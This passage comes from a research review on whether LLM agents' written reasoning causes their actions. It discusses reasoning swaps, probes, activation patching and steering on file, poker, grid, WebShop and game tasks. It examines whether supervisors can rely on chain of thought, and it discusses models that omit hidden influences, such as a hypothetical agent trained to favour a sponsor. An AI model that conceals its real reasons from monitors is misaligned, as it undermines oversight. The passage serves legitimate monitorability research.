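When the reasoning is held fixed, the history shown to the model hardly affects its action. The reasoning written for B leads to a move about a third of the time in either copy, and to some other command the rest of the time. Without reasoning, the model responds to each copy with the action that fits the other, because it acts on the opening value and misses the toggle.

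The result was weaker for Qwen3.5-9B on toggled files. Its own reasoning cut moves of the locked file from 98 to 7 in 303 pairs but didn't increase moves of the unlocked file (13 without reasoning, 12 with it), so swapping the reasoning could change little. When no toggle had occurred, both models followed the swapped reasoning. With it, Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file in 41 of 104 pairs, compared with none when it used its own reasoning.

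The history also has some influence on the action that doesn't go through the written reasoning, although this rarely changed the command. In Qwen3-8B's pairs without a toggle, replacing the reasoning for the locked copy with the reasoning for the unlocked one raised the average log-probability of the move by 15.7. Changing the history instead raised it by 7.5.

In a further test, reversing only the statements about the file's lock changed whether the model moved the file in just one pair. In one edited example, Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning lists alpha.log as unlocked but still ends with a note not to touch it, and the agent leaves it alone. The action seems to follow the plan at the end of the reasoning, even when an earlier statement contradicts it.

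When the written plan is swapped for a different one, the model acts on the new plan, so the plan has to be in the text to have its effect. Someone who thinks the action is settled early could still argue that the hidden state had already determined which plan the model would write, and the swaps can't rule that out.

### Asking the model about the state

Mouseli and Moayedi found that a supervisor who asks an agent whether a file is locked, without using its reasoning, can get an outdated answer. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers had an AUROC of 0.99 when the last value written in the prompt was still correct. After an odd number of toggles, which make that value wrong, the AUROC fell to 0.28. A score so far below 0.5 means that the model usually gave the outdated answer. With its own reasoning in the prompt, the AUROC was 0.77. Probes on the hidden state before the model writes anything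 did little better than a simple classifier that read the prompt. Over all cases, the probes' accuracy was 0.79 and the classifier's was 0.77, weighted so that locked and unlocked files count equally.

The other problem is that the answer and the action depend on different parts of the prompt. The authors showed this with activation patching on pairs of prompts that differ in one lock value. They followed the same history with either the question about the lock or the request for a command, and copied hidden states from the locked version into the unlocked one at a chosen group of tokens. The effect is

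R = (x_patched − x_unlocked) / (x_locked − x_unlocked)

where x is the model's preference for the answer "locked" in one case and the log-probability of the move in the other. R is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it reproduces the whole difference between the two versions.

Patching the history after the word that differs gave an R of up to 0.57 for Qwen3-8B's action, in the middle layers, but at most 0.19 for its answer. Patching the question's tokens gave up to 0.72 for the answer. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern. The model seems to look up the lock when it reads the question, but to draw on information spread over the earlier steps when it writes the command. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence about what the agent will do. None of the patched agents were reasoning, so these results don't show how written reasoning affects the command.

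Both models come from one developer, the task is small, and the swaps test single decisions instead of whole trajectories. Even so, the results are the most direct evidence so far that an agent's action depends on what it has written.

### From reasoning to conclusion, and from conclusion to action

The edited traces suggest that we should ask separately whether the agent does what it concludes and whether its conclusion follows from its reasoning. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) measured both in simulated games of Texas Hold'em poker.

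Agents rarely depart from their stated conclusion. When the prompt told a poker agent to state its decision on a labelled line before acting, the action contradicted that line in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. A program that searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise" reported contradictions in 26.4 per cent of cases for Haiku and 22.0 per cent for Flash-Lite. Most of that gap comes from the program's errors. The reasoning mentions several options before settling on one, and the program took the last matching phrase, which was often the wrong one. It also found no conclusion in about half of Haiku's responses. DeepSeek-Reasoner returns its reasoning separately from its answer, so the program had almost nothing to search, and only 62 per cent of its responses included the labelled line.

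The low rates are weaker support for this section's view than they look. The labelled decision comes just before the action in the same response, so the model only has to repeat what it just wrote. An agent that had made its choice before it began to reason would also pass this test.

To examine the earlier step, Wang had the agents write out their inputs and a rule. One input is *equity*, the estimated chance of winning the hand. The other is the *pot odds*, the amount needed to stay in divided by the size of the pot after that amount is added. The rule is to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call, which means matching the current bet. In one hand, Haiku estimated its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167, so the rule required a raise. Haiku restated the rule correctly but then called, citing the hand's "marginal strength against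 multiple opponents".

Haiku misapplied its rule in 33.4 per cent of its 653 interpretable errors. Poor estimates of equity accounted for 37.8 per cent, and the rest were close calls. In 99.5 per cent of the misapplications, Haiku chose a more cautious action than its rule required. If it had simply been bad at comparing numbers, it should have erred in both directions. DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in 3.1 per cent of its decisions, compared with 11.3 per cent for Haiku.

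Wang reads these cases as failures to draw the conclusion that the reasoning supports. In the example, though, Haiku's written reasoning includes a reason for not raising. The reasoning is inconsistent, but it may still describe what led to the call. Instructing the agent to apply the rule mechanically and add no caveats about the hand reduced misapplications from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions. We would expect this drop if the written caveats were causing the misapplications. But the instruction also told the agent that it must raise in such cases, which could have changed the action by itself.

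### When the decision becomes readable

If the text produces the action, a probe should detect the decision only after the model has done some of its reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues found the opposite for tool calls. Mendi and Bent, who studied an assistant that decides whether to speak in a group conversation, got results much closer to this prediction. They probed Qwen3-8B at four points in its reasoning. The probe's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68 at 25, 50 and 75 per cent of the way through, which they could not distinguish from their text-only classifier's score, and rose to 0.976 at the end.

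The high final score shows little, because the model has usually written its verdict by then. The flat scores before it are more informative. If the decision had been settled at the start, a probe would probably find some trace of it three-quarters of the way through. However, a linear probe with 196 examples could miss that trace, and probing full conversations instead of short reconstructed ones did find a modest early signal beyond what the text revealed.

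Other information was readable before the reasoning began. At that point, a probe could identify what kind of help the conversation needed, such as a correction or a definition, with an accuracy of 0.506 across five categories, where guessing gives 0.20. By the end of the reasoning, the accuracy had fallen to 0.335. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model recognises the situation when it reads the conversation and uses the reasoning to decide what to do.

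The same study also tested whether the reasoning affects the decision. With reasoning switched off, the untrained model spoke at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent, compared with 23.2 per cent with reasoning on. Cutting the reasoning short can therefore push the model towards speaking, whatever the missing text contained. Cutting it off halfway changed 27.7 per cent of decisions, while replacing all of it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3 per cent. The content of the first half thus preserved about 13 per cent of the decisions, at a point where no probe could yet read the outcome. The effect is modest, but we would expect it if the early reasoning helps to form a decision that does not exist yet.

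Experiments on models that only answer questions show that the need for written reasoning varies with the model and the task. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step of a model's reasoning, deleted everything after it, and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer fell. On arithmetic word problems, it fell by more than 96 per cent for both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B. On a set of logic problems, it fell by 84 per cent for Llama and 21 per cent for DeepSeek-Coder, but rose by 53 per cent for Gemma-2-9B. Gemma evidently didn't need its reasoning on these problems, yet it answered 99 per cent of them correctly, so a high score on a task doesn't show whether a model needs its reasoning.

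Ye and colleagues also found that the last 15 to 30 per cent of the reasoning steps had little or negative effect on the answer. This seems to conflict with the finding that a decision becomes readable only at the end. Perhaps written arithmetic contains its result before the closing lines, whereas a model judging whether to speak makes its decision in those lines.

### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

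The best-known objection to this view comes from experiments with hints. Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed that irrelevant features of a prompt can influence a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. In the experiment described earlier, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models seldom mentioned a hint they had used. If models so often omit what influenced their answers, their written reasoning may seem to have little to do with their actions.

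Reasoning can drive an action even when it leaves out something that influenced the agent. Suppose an agent is choosing between two kettles, A and B, on a page with a banner that says most customers choose B. The agent writes that B is cheaper and clicks B. Without the banner, it writes that only A's listing gives a capacity and clicks A. The banner may have changed which facts the agent wrote about, and the text then led to the click, or it may have changed the click directly, and the sentence about price had no effect. The agent doesn't mention the banner in either case, so counting how often agents mention such influences can't distinguish the two.

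A swap could test whether the written reasoning carries the banner's influence. One would paste the reasoning written with the banner present into the page without the banner and see what the agent clicks. If it still clicks B, the text was enough to carry the influence. Mouseli and Moayedi used this design with a lock value in place of the banner, and most of the influence went through the text. But a model has every reason to write about a lock value, so their result may not carry over to influences that a model leaves out of its reasoning.

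Korbak and colleagues point out that tests of faithfulness usually involve simple questions and don't separate necessity (whether a model has to write out its reasoning) from propensity (whether it tends to). A model needs hardly any serial computation to adopt an answer given as a hint in the prompt, so the necessity argument doesn't imply that the hint will appear in the written reasoning. The hint experiments therefore don't refute that argument for harder tasks.

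A supervisor can draw only limited conclusions from an agent's written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues concede that even when a task is hard enough to require written reasoning, the text may contain only the harmless part. If a developer had trained the kettle agent to favour a sponsor's products, the agent might have to write out a long search plan to find one, but never write that it was looking for the sponsor's name.

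## The view that agents hold information they do not act on

When the kettle agent opens B, which is too small, it may have failed to work out that A was the better choice. Or its hidden state may have contained that information, and the agent clicked B anyway. In that case, a probe could identify A as the better choice from the hidden state at that step.

Earlier work found a gap of this kind between a model's text and its actions. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), Gemma 2 27B chose repeatedly among options whose rewards it had to discover. It first wrote out a score for each option, the average reward so far plus a bonus for rarely tried options, and was then supposed to pick the option with the highest score. Its reasoning was correct 89 per cent of the time, but it often picked a different option. The paper calls this the *knowing-doing gap*. Luo and colleagues looked for a similar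 gap between a model's hidden state and its actions.

### What counts as the better action

Luo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B in WebShop and on a 5×5 grid. In the grid, the agent has 24 steps to reach a goal and sees only the four cells next to it. Each prompt lists every cell seen so far and whether it is free or blocked, so the agent doesn't have to remember the map. The 7B model still reached the goal on only 12.6 per cent of 1,400 maps. In 81.2 per cent of its runs, it got stuck at least once alternating between two actions. GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal on 54.6 per cent of maps and the 32B model on 58.1 per cent.

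The value of a move in the grid is

V(s, a) = −d(sₐ, g)

where sₐ is the cell the move leads to, g is the goal, and d is the length of the shortest path between them on the map so far, with unseen cells treated as free. If moving up leaves the agent three steps from the goal and moving right leaves it five steps away, the values are −3 and −5, and up is better. This definition uses only what the agent has seen, but it is optimistic. The prompt warns the model that an unseen cell may be blocked, so an agent that cautiously keeps to cells it knows are free can count as wrong.

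The WebShop values are the averages over 40 continuations described earlier. Each average can have a standard error of up to about 0.08, so some pairs with close values will have the wrong label. Luo and colleagues also kept only pages where the model's choice varied across 48 samples, which favours pages where it has no firm preference.

The grid probe is a linear map from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt to the values of the four moves. For WebShop, the researchers averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each product's identifier in the prompt. They then trained a linear classifier on the difference between two products' averages to predict which product had the higher value. Both probes use hidden states from before the model writes anything.

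The grid baseline ranks moves by their distance to the goal, ignoring obstacles. The probe does better where a known obstacle forces a detour, so it uses more than the positions of the agent and the goal. The WebShop baseline ranks products by how many words they share with the instruction, giving more weight to rare words. This baseline already does well, so the probe may partly be detecting an obvious match between the listing and the request. Unlike the probes, neither baseline is trained on examples, so a classifier trained on the prompt text would be a fairer comparison.

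### Right probe, wrong move

The table shows how often the probe and the agent identified the better action, as a percentage of decision states.

| Task and model | Both right | Only probe right | Only agent right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6 | 58.3 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0 | 34.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4 | 43.9 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
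| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5 | 39.8 | 12.7 | 5.0 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4 | 39.8 | 9.5 | 10.3 |

In the first row, the probe finds the best move in 39.6 + 58.3 = 97.9 per cent of states. The agent makes a best move in only 39.6 / 97.9 = 40 per cent of those, so the probe's top-ranked move is a poor predictor of what the agent will do next. A supervisor who used it to predict the agent's next move would be correct in at most 39.9 per cent of states, because the prediction can only be correct when the probe and the agent are both right or both wrong. A random guess among four moves would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

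Luo and colleagues call this pattern *value-policy dissociation*. The important finding is that the probe is so accurate on states where the agent errs. They also stress that the reverse is rare. In the grid, the probe alone is right in 34.2 to 58.3 per cent of states, and the agent alone in 0.1 to 1.8 per cent. But when a probe is right 98 per cent of the time and an agent 41 per cent, the probe must be right alone far more often than the agent, however the two are related.

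The connection is weaker still in the WebShop rows. Qwen2.5-7B chooses the better product 48 per cent of the time when the probe is right and 53 per cent of the time when it is wrong, so the probe's success barely predicts the agent's. The selection of pages probably contributes to this, because we would expect a model with no firm preference between two products to pick the better one about half the time.

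### Why pushing along the probe's direction does little

If the agent used the decoded value to choose, raising that value for one action should make the agent more likely to take it. Luo and colleagues edited the hidden state at several strengths α and measured the change in

log π(a⁺ | s) − log π(a⁻ | s)

where a⁺ is the action the probe favours and a⁻ is the alternative. In the grid, they first used the smallest edit that would change the probe's reading by the desired amount. The model's preference barely moved. Larger edits in the same direction worked at some layers, but the pattern wasn't consistent across the two tasks.

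A probe relies on whichever parts of the hidden state best separate good actions from bad ones, and later layers may use other parts. For example, a hidden state might have only two coordinates. When an action's value rises by 1, the first coordinate rises by 1 with hardly any noise, and the second rises by 5 with a lot of noise. The probe will depend almost entirely on the first coordinate. If the layers that choose the action use the second, shifting the hidden state along the probe's direction will change the probe's output but not the choice of action.

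Luo and colleagues therefore fitted the relation in the opposite direction. Their method, *Natural Value Transport* (NVT), learns how the hidden state changes when the value changes. For each training pair i, let Δvᵢ be the difference in value and Δhᵢ the difference in hidden state. NVT finds the matrix B that minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ‖Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖²

where wᵢ is the weight of each pair and λ penalises large entries in B. To change the value by δv, one adds αBδv to the hidden state. In WebShop, Δvᵢ is a single number, and the solution is

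B = Σᵢ wᵢΔvᵢΔhᵢ / (Σᵢ wᵢΔvᵢ² + λ)

This is roughly the average change in the hidden state per unit of value. With enough data, B is close to (1, 5) in the two-coordinate example, so the edit also changes the coordinate that affects the choice.

Each WebShop pair is two products on the same page, and each grid pair is two prompts that differ only in whether one cell is blocked. The value differences for grid pairs come from the probe's readings. NVT shifted preferences towards the favoured action more consistently than the probe's direction did, mainly in later layers. Neither random edits of the same size nor a scrambled version of NVT reproduced the pattern.

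This is good evidence that the direction of the edit matters, but it doesn't show that the edit changes only value. B also captures everything that tends to change along with value. For example, blocking a cell changes the model's record of the map as well as the value of its moves, and a better product usually has a listing that matches the request more closely. The later layers may be responding to the map or to how well the listing matches the request.

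### Steering a whole run

Luo and colleagues then combined the two tools. At each decision, the probe picked an action and NVT pushed the model towards it. They measured the success rate in the grid and the average reward in WebShop.

| Task and model | Runs | Outcome | Runs with a loop | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 0.14 → 0.30 | 85% → 64% | 24.2% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 43% → 38% | 16.9% |
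| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 0.59 → 0.68 | 41% → 32% | 37.3% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 → 0.501 | 7.2% → 6.1% | 42.3% |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 → 0.458 | 15.5% → 14.9% | 16.5% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 → 0.452 | 2.0% → 1.8% | 55.1% |

Every outcome improved, but the grid results are hard to interpret. The paper reports no complete runs with random edits, and an agent that loops in 85 per cent of its runs might benefit from any disturbance that breaks the loop. Luo and colleagues also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the grid with the highest-scored valid move. If they did this only in the steered runs, it could account for some of the gain.

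The 32B model's rise from 0.358 to 0.452 in WebShop is more convincing, because loops were already rare in those runs. Its rate of invalid actions also fell, from 9.7 to 6.2 per cent, so better choices between products may not explain all of the improvement.

The gains are small compared with what the probe can read. The 7B model still failed on 70 of the 100 grid maps, although the probe could identify the best move almost every time. Luo and colleagues chose not to make the agent take the probe's move, because they wanted to know whether the model's own processing could use the information.

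### Beliefs about an opponent

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found similar gaps in three games where a player has to infer something hidden:

- *Repeated matrix games*: two players choose A or B at the same time, round after round. The prompt gives the payoffs and all past actions, but not the probability with which the opponent plays each action.
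- *Generalised Kuhn Poker*: three players bet on who holds the highest card from a deck of 20, without seeing each other's cards.
- *The Chameleon*: four players each give a one-word clue to a secret word. One of them, the chameleon, doesn't know the word and tries to blend in, and the others try to identify that player.

The models were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, and in the matrix games and poker they had to reply with only an action. The paper defines *internal belief* as the estimate that a linear probe recovers from the hidden state just before the action, and compares it with the model's answer when asked directly. The internal belief was more accurate than the direct answer for four of the five hidden quantities. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, which was estimated without a probe by comparing the hidden state with the model's own representations of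 the candidate words.

The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from thousands of games with known answers. The researchers drew each opponent's probability of playing A uniformly between 0 and 1, so if an opponent has played A in both of the first two rounds, the best estimate of that probability is (2 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 75 per cent. The probe can learn this from its training games. But the prompt doesn't describe how the researchers chose the opponents, so the model might reasonably reply that this opponent always plays A.

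A further test suggests that some of the calculation happens in the model rather than in the probe. Sobotka and colleagues trained another linear predictor on the information in the prompt, such as past actions and payoffs. It did nearly as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which takes little more than counting. But it did no better than chance at finding the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, while the probe did clearly better.

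The internal beliefs became less reliable as a game went on. In one version, the prompt says that the opponent is one of two types. Type 1 plays A with probability 0.28 and type 2 with probability 0.63. Each time the opponent plays A, Bayes' rule requires the log-odds of type 1 against type 2 to change by

ln(0.28 / 0.63) = −0.81

If the probability of type 1 is 50 per cent, a single A lowers it to 31 per cent. The required change in log-odds is the same in round 15 as in round 2.

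Sobotka and colleagues measured the correlation between changes in the internal belief and the changes that Bayes' rule requires. This correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the matrix games and by the third turn of the other two games. Llama's early changes were about the right size, but it increasingly underreacted to new evidence. The models' stated beliefs drifted too, which suggests that the probe isn't the only cause.

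### What the beliefs are worth

Sobotka and colleagues steered the models by adding the probe's weights to the hidden state. For example, they pushed a poker agent towards the belief that its opponent held a high card, then checked whether it acted more as it would against an opponent who really held one. In the matrix games, steering moved the agent's choices in the right direction in about 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Results were close to chance for gpt-oss in poker and for all three models in The Chameleon.

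Weak steering could mean that the probe found the wrong direction, as in the two-coordinate example. A different test avoids this problem because it doesn't edit the hidden state. For each matrix game, the test uses the model's internal belief about the opponent to calculate which action would earn the most if that belief were true. It then compares that action's expected payoff with the payoff from the model's own choice probabilities. The calculated action earned more in about 95 per cent of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it achieved 96.2 per cent of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the opponent would have allowed. Llama's own play closed only 34.4 per cent of the gap between random and optimal play.

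The 95 per cent figure measures how often the model could have done better, not by how much. If the model gives the better action a probability of 0.9, a rule that always takes that action still does slightly better, so the game counts as a gain. The paper reports that its conclusion also holds when the model always plays its most probable action.

Many of these errors may have nothing to do with beliefs. In the paper's sample prompt, B earns 9.6 points if the opponent plays A and 7.9 if the opponent plays B, while A earns 4.2 and 4.4, so B is better whatever the opponent does. The researchers drew the payoffs at random from the same range, and in half of all such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. A model that picks the worse action in these games has failed to compare payoffs, and no belief about the opponent would have helped. The comparison needs another baseline,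 such as the best action against an opponent who plays A and B equally often.

The letters used to label the actions also influenced the choice. Llama often gave the better action a probability above 0.9 when it was labeled A, but a much lower one when it was labeled B. The bias toward A remained when the researchers listed B first.

In another test, writing the decoded belief into the prompt changed the models' actions considerably but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. If the only problem were that the belief failed to reach the part of the network that chooses the action, writing it out should have helped more. The models also seem to have trouble turning a belief into a choice when they can't reason first. This requires weighting each payoff by the probability of the opponent's action, adding up the results and comparing the totals, all before writing a single letter.

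### Whether the model has the information in a usable form

A sceptic can reply that the probe combines the information itself. Suppose the kettle agent's hidden state records separately whether each product has the right colour, price and capacity. A probe trained on action values will learn to add these up and will rank A above B, even if the model never adds them up. In that case, it would be misleading to say that the model knew A was better and ignored this.

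Sobotka and colleagues answer that each component of the network starts by applying a linear map to the hidden state, so the next layer could use anything a linear probe can recover. They also say that if the information only partly reached the decision, that would be one cause of the gap, not an alternative to it. This seems right, but it shows only that the next layer could use the information. The probe learned its weights from thousands of labelled examples, and training may not have given the model similar weights for a game with invented payoffs. The evidence against the sceptic is stronger where the target isn't a simple sum, as with detours in the grid and Nash equilibria.

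*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* shows how hard it can be to tell what a probe has found. It counts a tool as necessary if the model fails a question at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, four models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families made the wrong choice about calling a calculator on 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of arithmetic problems. For most of these errors in the two models examined further, a probe on the hidden state had correctly predicted whether the calculator was necessary. The paper concludes that the models recognise the need for a tool but fail to act on it.

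However, the probe may be detecting how hard the problem looks. A long multiplication looks harder than a short sum, and the probe was less successful on factual questions, where the wording gives little clue to the difficulty. Also, not every mismatch is a failure. Qwen3-8B called the calculator unnecessarily on 38.2 per cent of the arithmetic problems, which may be a sensible precaution.

The probe was useful regardless of what it had detected. When the researchers used it to control whether the model called the tool, Qwen3-8B's mismatch rate fell from 41.6 to 9.4 per cent on unseen arithmetic problems and from 30.5 to 19.9 per cent on factual questions.

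Even when a model has usable information, a choice that turns out badly may have been reasonable given what the model could see. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) argues that measuring how much the knowing-doing gap hurts performance requires comparing the agent with a reference policy that has exactly the same information. It proposes a 26-week stock-management task in which a Bayesian program receives the same weekly observations as the agent. Luo and colleagues' grid comes close to this standard, but their WebShop values depend partly on details that appear only after the agent clicks. If B's listing omits its capacity, it may be reasonable to open B and check, even if runs that start with B tend to end badly.

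*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) suggests another cause. In some games, the best policy is to choose at random with particular probabilities, and a model may work out those probabilities but be unable to sample from them. This could explain some failures in poker, but not failures in a grid where one move is clearly better.

### Larger models and models that reason

Most of these experiments used models with no more than 70 billion parameters and gave them little or no room to reason. In the Luo experiments, the larger Qwen model had a smaller gap than the smaller one in the grid (34.2 per cent of states, compared with 58.3), but not much smaller in WebShop. GPT-OSS-20B, which is trained to reason, still had a gap when it ran at its lowest reasoning setting. The researchers probed its hidden state before it reasoned, and in 37.5 per cent of the grid states where the probe found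 the best move, the model then made a worse one.

Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers couldn't access these models' hidden states, so they could only compare actions with stated beliefs. For GPT-5.4 mini, acting on its stated belief would have raised the payoff in 8.5 per cent of matrix games with two actions and 28.1 per cent of those with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned before they answered, which mostly removed the preference for particular letters and slowed the drift from Bayes' rule but didn't stop it.

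Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, compared the same model before and after it reasoned. They placed gpt-oss-20b in a 9×9 grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used probes to estimate where the hidden state placed the agent, and inferred how much the agent valued each state from the moves it made. Their *belief-action gap* is the expected value lost by not taking the best single action under the decoded belief:

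R = maxₐ′ E[g(s′ₐ′)] − E[g(s′ₐ)]

Here a is the action taken, s′ₐ is the state it leads to, g is the inferred value of a state, and E averages over the decoded belief about the current state. Suppose the decoded belief places the agent in one cell with probability 0.8 and in another with probability 0.2. In the first cell, moving up leads to a state with value 2 and moving right to a state with value 1. In the second, moving up leads to a state with value 0 and moving right to a state with value 3. The expected value of moving up is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6, and that of moving right is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the agent moves right, R is 1.6 − 1.4 = 0.2.

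Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced an action before any reasoning and 0.268 after reasoning. But the decoded location became less precise. The probe placed the agent within one cell of its true position in 95.5 per cent of unseen states before reasoning and only 60.8 per cent after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings actions closer to the available information without making that information more precise. The prompt still showed the whole grid, and the last tokens of the reasoning may carry less information about location and more about the chosen move, so the fall in precision doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost track of its position.

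The size of the improvement is uncertain because it depends on inferred values, which predicted the agent's moves with an accuracy of 29.2 per cent before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after. Guessing among the four moves would give 25 per cent. Okcu and colleagues also fitted the two sets of values separately, so some of the fall in R may come from a better description of what the agent prefers. Other grid agents make moves that mostly fit the map decoded from their hidden states, so a mismatch between the two is not inevitable.

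Questioning the model directly gave similar results without relying on inferred values. In three examples, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction and moved that way anyway. In a separate set of runs, the researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points to ask which move it preferred and to ask six questions about its current surroundings. The preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. This agent therefore rarely changes its preferred move because it has corrected a factual error.

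Changing the written reasoning affected the move much more than changing the hidden states did. In a swap like Mouseli and Moayedi's, Okcu and colleagues pasted part of the reasoning from one decision into the prompt for another and made the model choose immediately. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the pasted reasoning and 0.13 to 0.17 to its original move. Steering the hidden state towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6 per cent of cases, the same rate as steering it in a random direction. Replacing the hidden states of the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from another decision raised the rate to 20.8 per cent. These edits covered only a short stretch of the reasoning, so the rest of the text could still support the original move.

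## Whether a readable answer is already a decision

Esakkiraja and colleagues could predict a tool call before the model had written any reasoning, and they took this as evidence that the model had already made its choice. Someone who thinks that the reasoning produces the action can accept the prediction and reject the conclusion. A probe learns whatever separates its examples, and there are at least four ways it can predict a click on kettle B without reading a decision:

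- *It reads the next word.* The agent is comparing the kettles and is about to write "B". The hidden state must carry what the model needs to produce that token, even if the agent goes on to choose A.
- *It reads the prompt.* The agent usually clicks the cheaper kettle, and the probe picks up the prices.
- *It copies the text.* The agent has already written "so I'll open B".
- *It learns the task itself.* With enough weights and examples, a probe can work out which pages lead to which clicks, whatever the model has computed.

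### Two probes at the same token

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the next word from the decision by fitting two probes to the same hidden states. One predicts M, the candidate the model is about to name, and the other predicts F, the answer it finally gives. They call the method *emission-controlled dual-target probing*, where emission means writing a token.

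Their main task, DecisionDepth, is a set of synthetic puzzles in which the model follows rules to pick one of several candidates. Every candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random place, so no surface feature reveals the answer. The models wrote out their reasoning and then an answer line. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7 per cent of 1,040 puzzles. The researchers kept the correct runs in which the model named a wrong candidate before it first named the right one. They took the hidden state at the token just before that wrong name, where M and F always differ.

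The two targets have different chance levels. If there are K candidates, a guess at F is right 1/K of the time. M is never the correct answer in these runs, so a probe that had learned only to rule out the correct answer would be right 1/(K − 1) of the time. With five candidates, the chance levels are 20 per cent for F and 25 per cent for M. The *emission gap* compares how far each probe exceeds its own chance level, averaged over the puzzles:

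Δ = [accuracy(M) − mean of 1/(K − 1)] − [accuracy(F) − mean of 1/K]

For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives

(0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186) = 0.732 − 0.035 ≈ 0.70

The probe for M almost always identifies the name the model is about to write. The probe for F, trained on the same states, does barely better than guessing. The table shows the accuracies for this case and two others, with chance levels in brackets.

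| Task and model | Runs | Next mention (M) | Final answer (F) | Emission gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecisionDepth, Qwen3.5-4B | 353 | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) | 0.696 |
| DecisionDepth, Llama-3.1-8B | 308 | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) | 0.575 |
| Logical deduction, Qwen3.5-4B | 379 | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) | 0.511 |

The accuracies and gaps are medians over three trainings of the probe, so the gaps don't always match the other columns. The last row is weaker evidence because it uses a set that includes positions after the answer had appeared in the text. Han and colleagues used this set because only 61 logical deduction runs named a wrong candidate before the right one.

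These states come from the last layer, where a hidden state can affect only the next token. When Mouseli and Moayedi patched the last layer of their file agent at the final token of the prompt, the patch changed only the probability of "mv", the first token of the command, not the choice of file. The emission gap also appears at earlier layers. In Qwen3.5-4B, the next mention was readable from layer 20 of 32 with an accuracy of 0.906, while accuracy for the final answer stayed near chance at every layer tested.

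The final answer becomes readable when the model is about to write it. Han and colleagues aligned the runs at the point where the answer's name first appears in the model's conclusion. The probe for F had an accuracy of 0.182 sixteen tokens before the name, 0.393 four tokens before, and 0.857 one token before. Two tokens after the name, its accuracy was back down to 0.389. We wouldn't expect a decision to fade as soon as the model states it, so most of this peak probably reflects the name itself.

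The low scores for F could also mean that the probe is too weak to find an answer that is there. To check this, the researchers added the model's own vector for the correct candidate to each hidden state and retrained the probe. For Qwen3.5-4B on DecisionDepth, accuracy was 0.975 with the full vector, 0.317 with a tenth of it and 0.249 with about a thirtieth. Accuracy on the unmodified states was 0.221, so any natural signal of the same form must be weaker than the smallest one they added. The model could still encode its answer in some other direction, which this check would miss. On logical deduction, the probe failed to detect even the one-tenth signal, so its low score there is weaker evidence that the answer is absent.

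Models can also hardly do the DecisionDepth task without writing out their reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B solves 17.8 per cent of the puzzles when it has to answer at once, which is no better than guessing, and 51.1 per cent when it reasons first. The final answer may be missing from the hidden state because the model hasn't worked it out yet.

### A case where the answer comes first

The same authors report a counterexample. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, with thinking mode on. The probes read the hidden states of all the text so far, as in the DeepSeek-R1 experiments by Boppana and colleagues. At each position in the reasoning, M was the first option letter the model referred to in the next 64 tokens. The researchers scored every position where M differed from F.

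Here the final answer was the easier target. At layer 22, the probe for F beat a constant guess of the most common letter by 0.628, and the probe for M beat it by only 0.230, over 467 questions. The sizes aren't directly comparable, because F stays the same throughout a run while M keeps changing. But the probe for F was clearly reading something real:

- On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8 per cent of the time and the correct letter 11.5 per cent of the time. It follows the model's choice, not the truth.
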